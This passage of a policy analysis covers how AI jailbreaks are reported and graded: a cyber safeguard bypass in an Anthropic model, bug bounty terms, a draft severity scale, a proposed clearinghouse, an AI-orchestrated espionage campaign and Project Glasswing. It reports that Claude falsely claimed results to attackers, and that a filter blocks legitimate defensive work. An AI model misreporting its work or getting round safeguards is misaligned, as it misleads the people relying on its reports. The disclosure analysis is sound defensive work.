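The comparison also showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 would help with the same tasks. There is no public sign that Anthropic told either company before it published the results. OpenAI could read about GPT-5.5 in Anthropic's public statement of 12 June. Moonshot AI is outside the Forum's agreement, but the agreement would have allowed Anthropic or Amazon to send OpenAI the full report privately, and either may have done so without announcing it.

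OpenAI had a practical reason to want the details, because its next model, GPT-5.6, was on hold while the company had daily technical discussions with the government. Axios reported that OpenAI did not know what was being said in the government's talks with Anthropic. It therefore had to prepare GPT-5.6 for approval without knowing which changes officials were demanding from its closest competitor.

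Whether OpenAI needed to fix GPT-5.5 depends on who was right about the bypass. If Fable 5 had only done ordinary defensive work, GPT-5.5 needed no change. If Fable 5's answers were dangerous enough to justify withdrawing the model, someone who could show the evidence should have promptly told OpenAI and Moonshot AI about them.

### The repair and its cost

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

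In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter for the behaviour in Amazon's report. A US official told Axios that Anthropic had wanted to prove it had already fixed the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate, so Anthropic made further changes. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still have a gap. But the official was unnamed, and Anthropic needed the government's approval. If CAISI published its tests, other developers could see what standard it had applied.

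The new filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the model may provide some information in the rest, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure doesn't show how well the filter would stop other techniques.

When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, so for code as simple as Amazon's, the repair does little to hinder an attacker. The repair matters more if the bypass would also have worked on difficult flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, a possibility that Anthropic's comparison left open.

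The filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no figure, and the figure could decide whether the repair was worthwhile. Suppose that users send a million coding requests a day and 100 of them use Amazon's technique. The filter stops about 99 of those. If it also wrongly stops one in every thousand of the others, it interrupts about 1,000 legitimate requests, or ten for every attack. If it wrongly stops one in a hundred, it interrupts about 10,000. (All these numbers except the 99% are invented.)

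Moussouris had warned in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this had now happened. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so when the filter blocks their defensive work they have to continue with a weaker model. She also thought other US developers were under pressure to add oversensitive filters to avoid similar controls. If so, the finding changed rivals' models more because their owners feared the government than because of anything they learned about the bypass.

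### What Anthropic promised the government

Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. When it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will investigate quickly and notify the appropriate government officials. It will also let the government test the safeguards Anthropic builds in response, and share its threat reports with the government before publishing them.

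Anthropic will give selected agencies earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own staff available to help. It also promised to provide computing power for government research and to take part in a clearinghouse for software flaws that the June executive order set up. To catch problems sooner, it started a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, with a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

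The promise to notify the government covers only "significant" jailbreaks, and Anthropic considered Amazon's minor. Even if the promise had been in place in June, Anthropic could have judged the report minor and told nobody. The promise also sets no deadline and does not require telling the owners of other models with the same weakness. Earlier access might not have prevented the dispute either, since the government tested Fable 5's safeguards before the release and did not object.

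The government has made no matching public promise to give a developer its evidence in writing before ordering a model offline. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some export restrictions on AI models may be justified, told CyberScoop that decisions like this one need clear rules and consistent standards.

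Without such rules, companies may become more reluctant to share findings with officials. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models, according to Nolan. Companies that find flaws may also hesitate to report them. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that the company had "snitched", and some regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

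## How outside researchers report jailbreaks and how severity is graded

Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive could take a finding directly to the Treasury secretary. Most people who find jailbreaks have no such contacts. Suppose an independent researcher finds a prompt that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI to give instructions for a chemical weapon. All five companies need the prompt to fix their models, and a government may want to know that it exists. If the researcher posts it online, attackers can use it before any company has blocked it.

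*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares what the five companies offer outside researchers who report jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an individual, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They are not neutral, because FAR.AI might get work from the independent body they propose.

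### Where a report can go

| Channel | Who may submit | Confidentiality | Telling another owner or a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Applicants OpenAI accepts | Agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's model-safety bounty | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Agreement covers all jailbreaks, even resolved ones | Only with Anthropic's consent |
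| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | No agreement, but the researcher coordinates the date of publication with Anthropic | Other affected owners allowed; governments not mentioned |
| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | None mentioned | No restriction mentioned |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | None mentioned | No restriction mentioned |
| Meta | No channel for jailbreaks | – | – |

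Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* supports this account of the bounty. The company reviews applications on a rolling basis and requires everyone it accepts to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds an ordinary software flaw that affects several AI services to report it separately to each one. But a bounty participant who finds a prompt that gets nerve-agent instructions from both Anthropic's model and another company's needs permission to tell the other company.

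Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant in either bounty may report the same jailbreak elsewhere. If it isn't allowed, the researcher with the five-company jailbreak could be unable to warn Anthropic after joining OpenAI's programme, or OpenAI after joining Anthropic's. The bounty agreement binds the researcher but not necessarily the company, so OpenAI or Anthropic could pass the jailbreak to Google and Meta through the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. SpaceXAI would still not be told, because it is not a member.

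The companies have a good reason to want secrecy before a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that secrecy after a fix mostly protects a company's reputation, but that is too strong, because an attacker could reword a blocked prompt or try it on another company's model. Their proposed terms would deal with this problem by having researchers keep the full prompts and harmful answers private. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers.

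Anthropic's cyber programme already comes close to this. The company set it up after the dispute over Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why it is so much more open than the bounty for biological and chemical jailbreaks. The difference in risk may also have played a part, since defenders can repair software once they know what a model has found, but they can't patch a pathogen. That would justify keeping biological prompts secret for longer, but not withholding them from another company whose model gives the same answers. The cyber programme also pays nothing, although Anthropic itself has warned that some people may sell jailbreaks on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels.

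### Companies without a jailbreak programme

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gives no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, on which Google states that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe how a harmful answer was produced, which an engineer would need to know.

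Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's reason, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if lasting fixes take years, the engineers working on them need examples. Google's argument is a better reason for not promising to fix each jailbreak by a deadline than for not accepting reports.

SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

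Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports because they fear that plaintiffs could use a reply to prove negligence in a lawsuit. This is plausible, but a small team or a badly run inbox could equally explain one unanswered email.

Researchers also face legal risk. Asking a model for dangerous instructions breaks most developers' usage policies, and a company's promise not to sue security researchers may not apply if its security programme excludes jailbreaks.

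When Anthropic announced its bounty in 2024, it also invited anyone to email reports of safety problems in its current models, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the case when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to disclose a biological or chemical jailbreak safely. But emailing a company doesn't guarantee an answer, as Barton-Cooper learned from SpaceXAI, and Anthropic's address doesn't help the researcher reach the other four companies.

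Gleave knows people at most of the large developers, and says they listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Each developer also grades reports by its own criteria, which are often unpublished, so a jailbreak that gets the top grade at one company may get little attention at another.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

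At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreak severity that companies and governments could share. The company had already compared weaker models with Fable 5 to argue that Amazon's bypass was minor. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, instead describes a bypass that apparently produced information useful for cyberattacks. A common scale might not have produced agreement, but both sides would have had to specify what they disagreed on.

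The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

| Axis | Question | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (G) | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level answers, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences | Nothing beyond what attackers already have |
| Breadth (B) | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | Many | A single software flaw |
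| Ease of weaponisation (W) | How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | One prompt that works on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability (D) | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter |

Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4 and depends on the quality of the answers as well as their subject. If a model lists fifty possible flaws and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to pick them out, which lowers the gain. Ease of weaponisation concerns how much skill with language models a jailbreak requires, so a jailbreak can be useful to expert hackers and still be easy for a beginner to trigger.

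A grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores:

$$S = G + B + W + D \qquad \text{if } G > 0$$

The total determines which of five levels a jailbreak receives: CJS-0 (None or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

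Adding the scores together can hide large differences between jailbreaks. One jailbreak might score 1 on every axis, for a total of 4. Another might give experts something extremely dangerous but work on a single target, take great skill to use and be known only to a trusted reporter. It would score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes, so its total would also be 4.

Partly for this reason, the level from the sum is a minimum that graders may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single answer is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is possible in the near term, or the jailbreak is much worse in combination with another open finding. This rule prevents a company from lowering a grade after the scoring, but the company can still choose low scores in the first place.

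The discoverability axis also creates an awkward incentive for researchers to publish jailbreaks if a company uses the score to schedule repairs. A difficult jailbreak scores low while the researcher keeps it secret, which could delay its repair, and publishing it would raise the score immediately. The low score still makes sense as a measure of current danger, since fewer attackers have the technique.

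### Log4Shell at different dates

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that many Java programs use. NIST gave it the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), according to Beraud (2024). An attacker could run code on someone else's server by getting it to log specially written text, such as an entry in a search box. Rapid7 dates the first fix to 10 December 2021.

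Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. It grades the jailbreak as of December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool could find the flaw then, and as of today. The table adds a date between these two, and all its scores are invented except today's zero.

| When the model finds Log4Shell | What attackers could use instead | G | B | W | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
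| Before the flaw became public | Nothing | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Total of 5 |
| Two weeks after the first fix | Public descriptions and the fix itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Total of 2 |
| Today | Any security scanner | 0 | – | – | – | CJS-0 |

Breadth is zero throughout because this jailbreak finds only one flaw. On the first date, a grader would have good reason to raise the level, because Anthropic gives a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of a sufficiently dangerous answer.

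On the middle date, the score would depend on what the attacker asked the model to do. The flaw was already public, so finding it would have added little. But a model that wrote a working exploit could have saved an attacker time while many servers still ran the old version. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit writing partly because attackers can build exploits from public reports and patches.

The model does the same thing on all three dates, and the jailbreak has become harmless only in the sense that attackers no longer need it. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the base part of a score covers qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time, while a separate group of threat metrics covers what changes. A server that still runs the old version of Log4j is as easy to break into as it was in 2021.

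### Should severity fall as other models improve?

A jailbreak's CJS level can therefore drop without anyone fixing the jailbreak, if another company releases a model that gives the same help or an older tool improves.

There are good practical reasons to grade a jailbreak's severity against what attackers can already do without it. A team with ten reports and time to fix two should start with those that give attackers something new. Blocking a request that a free scanner can handle does little to stop attackers and hinders defenders who rely on the model. Without a baseline that moves as other tools improve, governments would also have a reason to treat a trivial bypass in a powerful model as an emergency.

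Anthropic measures an attacker's gain against what attackers already have, including "comparable publicly deployed resources". That phrase could mean other models used as their owners intend, or other models after someone has jailbroken them. The choice changes the grade for the prompt that works on five companies' models. If the baseline is the other four models in normal use, and they normally refuse, the prompt gives an attacker a large gain. If the grader compares each model with the other four after the same jailbreak, none of them adds anything, and all five companies could record the finding as CJS-0.

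0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for generative AI, avoids this result in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* by rating a jailbreak as more severe the more models and companies it affects. This suits someone who coordinates reports across the industry, because a jailbreak that affects five companies needs five repairs. The rating is less informative about how much harm an attacker could do with any of the models.

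Leaving jailbroken models out of the baseline also has a drawback, because real attackers will use them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. Testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with $300 can effectively get whatever help either of the jailbroken models can give. But if graders count that help as available, the companies with the weakest safeguards lower the severity ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks, which reduces the pressure to fix them.

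Rohin Shah, who directs safety work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the leaderboard's results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He has a point, since the price of breaking a model doesn't show how useful its answers are. But without published criteria, outsiders can't check a company's claim that a particular jailbreak is mild.

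A second objection is that a jailbreak that gains an attacker nothing on today's model may work on a much more capable successor. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek's V4-Pro worked unchanged on V4-Pro. If DeepSeek's staff had dismissed the earlier report because the older model was too weak to matter, they would have missed a warning about the new one.

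So a company can reasonably respond less urgently when a report's grade falls, but the lower grade is a bad reason to close the report. CVSS offers a way to handle both, because it scores the constant features of a vulnerability separately from those that change. A jailbreak report could permanently record which safeguard failed and how reliably the jailbreak defeated it, and give the capability gain with a date and a list of the models compared. One reasonable baseline would include ordinary tools, closed models as they respond without a jailbreak, and open-weight models with their refusals removed, since nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

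The industry hasn't agreed on a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question that might benefit from common practices across companies. Ferreira reported that the severity scale the Forum proposed in November 2026 also grades capability gain, along with scope and ease of deployment. Members will therefore need a common baseline for their grades to be comparable.

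### Who should keep the scale

For years, US federal agencies set deadlines for fixing security flaws largely by CVSS base scores, even though these severity scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with a decision method that takes such facts into account.

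Resilient Cyber expects the jailbreak scale to have a similar gap. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot, but none of the four axes directly measures what the model is connected to. The model's developer often doesn't know what it is connected to. A business that builds on the model does, and could adjust the grade for its own use if the developer shared the score for each axis as well as the final level.

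Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which its main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and the first step of the scale makes that defence decisive. This is a good reason for someone else to maintain the rule, though it doesn't make the rule wrong. Having the Frontier Model Forum maintain it would involve more than one company, but the Forum's members would still be grading jailbreaks of their own models.

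Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with many kinds of members, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The author has a stake in the answer as a founding member of the scoring project. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a standard that no single vendor controls and that covers biological and chemical misuse as well as hacking. They suggest that, until one exists, developers publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company's leaders overruled the expert, its published statistics would include that decision.

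### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Even with a better scale, the researcher would still have to submit the same jailbreak five times. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round from anyone whose identity it had checked. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against a standard that all the leading developers had helped to write, and outside specialists would check whether dangerous-looking answers were correct. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.

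After the embargo, the researcher could publish an account of the jailbreak and collect a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks it had received, how severe they were and how long each model's owner took to fix them. It could also host shared data for training filters. The clearinghouse would be separate from the one the US government runs for software flaws.

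This would solve most of the problem for the researcher with the five-company jailbreak. One report would reach OpenAI and SpaceXAI on the same day, and no company could keep the finding from the others. The published repair times would give figures that neither the developers nor the Forum now provide.

Developers may object most to the simultaneous notice to governments. In June, officials ordered Anthropic to restrict its model less than a day after hearing about a bypass, so a company might reasonably want a few days to investigate first. But letting developers delay the notice would give them control over what governments learn, which is one of the problems the clearinghouse is meant to solve. As a compromise, the clearinghouse could notify officials immediately of the finding and its provisional grade, and give the developer a short fixed period to dispute the grade. The clearinghouse's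 collection of working jailbreaks for many models would also be an obvious target for thieves.

Part of this system already exists. In July 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a team from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. When a flaw affects several companies' products, CERT/CC staff contact the companies, help arrange fixes and an embargo, and then publish an advisory.

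FLARE-AI gives researchers access to an experienced coordinator, CERT/CC, without anyone having to found a new organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part. CERT/CC can forward a jailbreak to Google or Meta, but it can't make either company fix it. CERT/CC would also need specialists to judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, which takes different skills from checking a software flaw.

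### Where the comparison with software fails

Coordinated disclosure in software was a compromise between researchers who wanted to publish their findings and companies that wanted to keep them secret. Researchers accepted an embargo, typically of a few months, and companies accepted publication afterward. During the embargo, researchers could still tell other affected parties in private. This experience is good evidence that competing companies can work through a neutral coordinator, and that a deadline can protect users without letting a company suppress a finding. Confidentiality agreements in bug bounties have weakened this arrangement in software too, so the problem did not start with AI companies.

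It is much harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fully fixed than when a software flaw has. Apache, the foundation that maintains Log4j, could change the faulty code and release a new version. An AI developer can block one prompt, but there are endless ways to ask for the same thing. Resilient Cyber reported that Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

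Repairs are still useful despite the proof. A filter that raises the cost of a jailbreak from $300 to $300,000 would stop most attackers, and FAR.AI's results show that some companies' safeguards are already much harder to break than others'. But a model that does well in one test may fail in another. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's comparison, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

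An embargo on a jailbreak therefore needs a fixed end date, rather than lasting until the problem is gone. By that date, the developer should have blocked the reported prompt and its obvious variations. The clearinghouse could then test new variations and publish how much harder the attack had become, which would be more informative than labelling it "resolved". The clearinghouse would also need a rule for when two differently worded prompts count as the same jailbreak. Otherwise, a company could make its repair times look shorter by counting each variation as a new case.

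The owner of a closed model can change a filter on its own servers and protect all its users at once, so the embargo on a jailbreak can often be shorter than for a software flaw like the one in Log4j. After Apache released its fix, every organisation that used Log4j still had to install the update, and many first had to find out which of their programs contained Log4j. Nobody can protect every user of an open-weight model at once, and a public advisory would mostly help the businesses and cloud companies that run the model.

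Users can also act on a software advisory by installing the new version. A business can respond to a jailbreak advisory by limiting what its agents may do, but an ordinary user can do little with it. Publishing a jailbreak advisory is mainly useful because researchers can then check whether the developer's repair works and whether other models have the same weakness.

Those checks have to continue after the embargo. A developer may train its next model from scratch, with new safeguards that nobody has tested against the old prompts. DeepSeek's experience shows that those prompts can still work. A clearinghouse would need to keep every report and retest it on each new model, including reports first graded CJS-0.

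## Warning the targets: an espionage campaign and Project Glasswing

A developer that receives a jailbreak report can change its own filters, but this doesn't help a company that attackers have already breached using the model, or a software project with a flaw that the next capable model will also find. Somebody has to warn them, and Anthropic has had to do so in both situations. In 2025 it warned targets of an espionage campaign, most of which could probably respond quickly. In 2026 it began reporting thousands of flaws to open-source projects, many of which can't keep up with the reports.

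### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and found that a group was using it to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic is highly confident that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly thirty large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

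Two months later it published a short post and a full report under the same title, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The dates in them are mostly approximate:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Detection | Mid-September 2025 |
| Account bans | Over the next ten days, as Anthropic identified the accounts |
| Notices to affected organisations | During the same ten days |
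| Work with the authorities | During the same ten days |
| Publication | 13 November 2025 |

Ten days is quick for working out the extent of such a campaign, but a company notified on the tenth day could have lost its data more than a week earlier. In one of Anthropic's examples, going through a database and downloading its contents took two to six hours. Late notice would still have helped, because Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, and the victim could lock them out. Anthropic hasn't said when in the ten days it told each target.

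Some of the time probably went into checking which break-ins had succeeded. Claude had often exaggerated its results to the attackers, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers' records were unreliable. But a first warning doesn't have to wait for that checking, because a bank's security team can start looking as soon as it hears that somebody has been trying to get in.

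Anthropic wrote that it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", which could mean all thirty or only those with confirmed break-ins. It also notified "industry partners" but didn't name them. Anthropic thought attackers were probably using other leading models in similar ways, so other developers had reason to search their own records for the group. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, then about six months old, allowed Anthropic to tell the other members who the attackers were and how they worked, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

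The report can be criticised for lacking technical indicators that others could use, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or digital fingerprints of their files. Without these, an organisation that Anthropic didn't notify can't search its own records for signs of the group. It gets only general advice, such as to try using AI to detect threats and respond to incidents. Outsiders also can't check the attribution to China.

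Anthropic could have left indicators out for several reasons. Attackers change servers, so a list of addresses was probably out of date by November. The group mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, so fingerprints of those files would have raised false alarms about legitimate testers. Anthropic may also have given indicators to the authorities privately. But old addresses still help find old break-ins, and a victim that Anthropic had missed would have needed them. Anthropic edited its post the day after publication without adding indicators or explaining their absence. It only added a link and corrected the stated speed of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

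Anthropic also gave no reason for the seven weeks between its ten-day response and publication. Other cases may have gone unpublished for longer. Anthropic's news index, *Security*, lists a misuse report from 10 September 2026 that covers the previous eight months. Anthropic may well have warned the known targets in those cases much sooner, but any targets it couldn't identify had to wait for the report.

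### Who got Claude Mythos Preview first

In April 2026, before any attack had happened, Anthropic warned that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and thought that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent their serious misuse.

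Anthropic therefore withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected defenders under an initiative it announced on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The eleven named partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. (Amazon, Google and Microsoft later also worked with Anthropic on the jailbreak severity scale.) More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could scan their own software and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work.

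The US government learned of the risk before the public did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, cited an Axios report that Anthropic had privately told top officials Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Attackers also had some notice, because in March Anthropic had accidentally published a draft post describing the model's hacking abilities.

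On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. They included power, water and healthcare organisations, but Anthropic didn't name them. In October it replaced the programme with three tiers of access, which qualified security professionals can apply for.

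Under the published terms, partners share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able", so a partner that finds a type of flaw its rivals' products probably share can decide for itself whether to tell them. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose, and to work with security organisations on recommendations. It suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

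Anthropic published a first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), after 45 days. By then its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The update gives totals and a few examples but little technical detail, because most of the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Other companies could learn from it to expect more flaws and patch faster, but not where the flaws were.

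### From the model to the maintainer

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model produces a list of possible, unchecked flaws, and Anthropic passes some of these to six outside security firms. For each flaw, a firm reproduces it, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainer.

Other candidates go to the maintainer without this outside check, sometimes because the maintainer asked for every candidate. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports by 2 November, 3,225 of them sent without the outside check. Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, states that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding it reports. That is hard to reconcile with the dashboard figures unless Anthropic's own staff checked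 most of the 3,225. Anthropic also warns on the dashboard that these reports may contain false positives.

While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash of its details in a public ledger. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text. Changing the text changes the hash, and nobody can practically recover the text from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can compute their hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger. A researcher with a jailbreak could use the same method to keep it secret now and prove later what they had found.

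The ledger is weaker evidence of when Anthropic knew about a flaw, because its dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) also points out that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. A hash doesn't show that a flaw is real, either. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, which they have to do for flaws that are still secret.

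### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, published a critical review of the project on 9 November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that the ledger did not mark as fixed. In his review, Garrity called the result "a staggering failure" and noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in two months.

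Anthropic's dashboard has a much higher figure, 629, for flaws that maintainers have patched. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still quoted that number on 30 November. The table combines Anthropic's counts with Garrity's. The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith's mailing-list message *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), which quotes the dashboard.

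| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

The dashboard figure is probably closer to the truth. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, compared the two counts and explained that the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix. The dashboard figure rose by 208 in two months, while the ledger gained 15. The ledger may lag because Anthropic waits for weeks after a patch before publishing the details, though the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) doesn't define "fixed". Garrity's own tracking also suggests that 217 is too low, since he found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue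 of software flaws.

VulnCheck compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives about 0.6%. But some candidates aren't real flaws, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The 629 patches are 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, as KIberblick noted, which may explain some of VulnCheck's sharp tone.

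Even so, 12% is low, and the trend is worrying. Between May and November, maintainers patched a fairly steady three or four flaws a day, while Anthropic went from sending about seven reports a day to more than forty. The September report total comes from the ledger, which may have been incomplete, and many of the newest reports were only weeks old in November. At that patching rate, maintainers would need three to four years to patch the other 4,458 flaws, if all of them need a patch.

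### Anthropic's explanation

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that it then allowed before publication, it had overlooked some patches that maintainers released without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

The 90-day period explained much less by November, because the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were by then all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, more than 900 would still have been open, although Anthropic has since dropped some reports as duplicates. Anthropic also reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws that had already been patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

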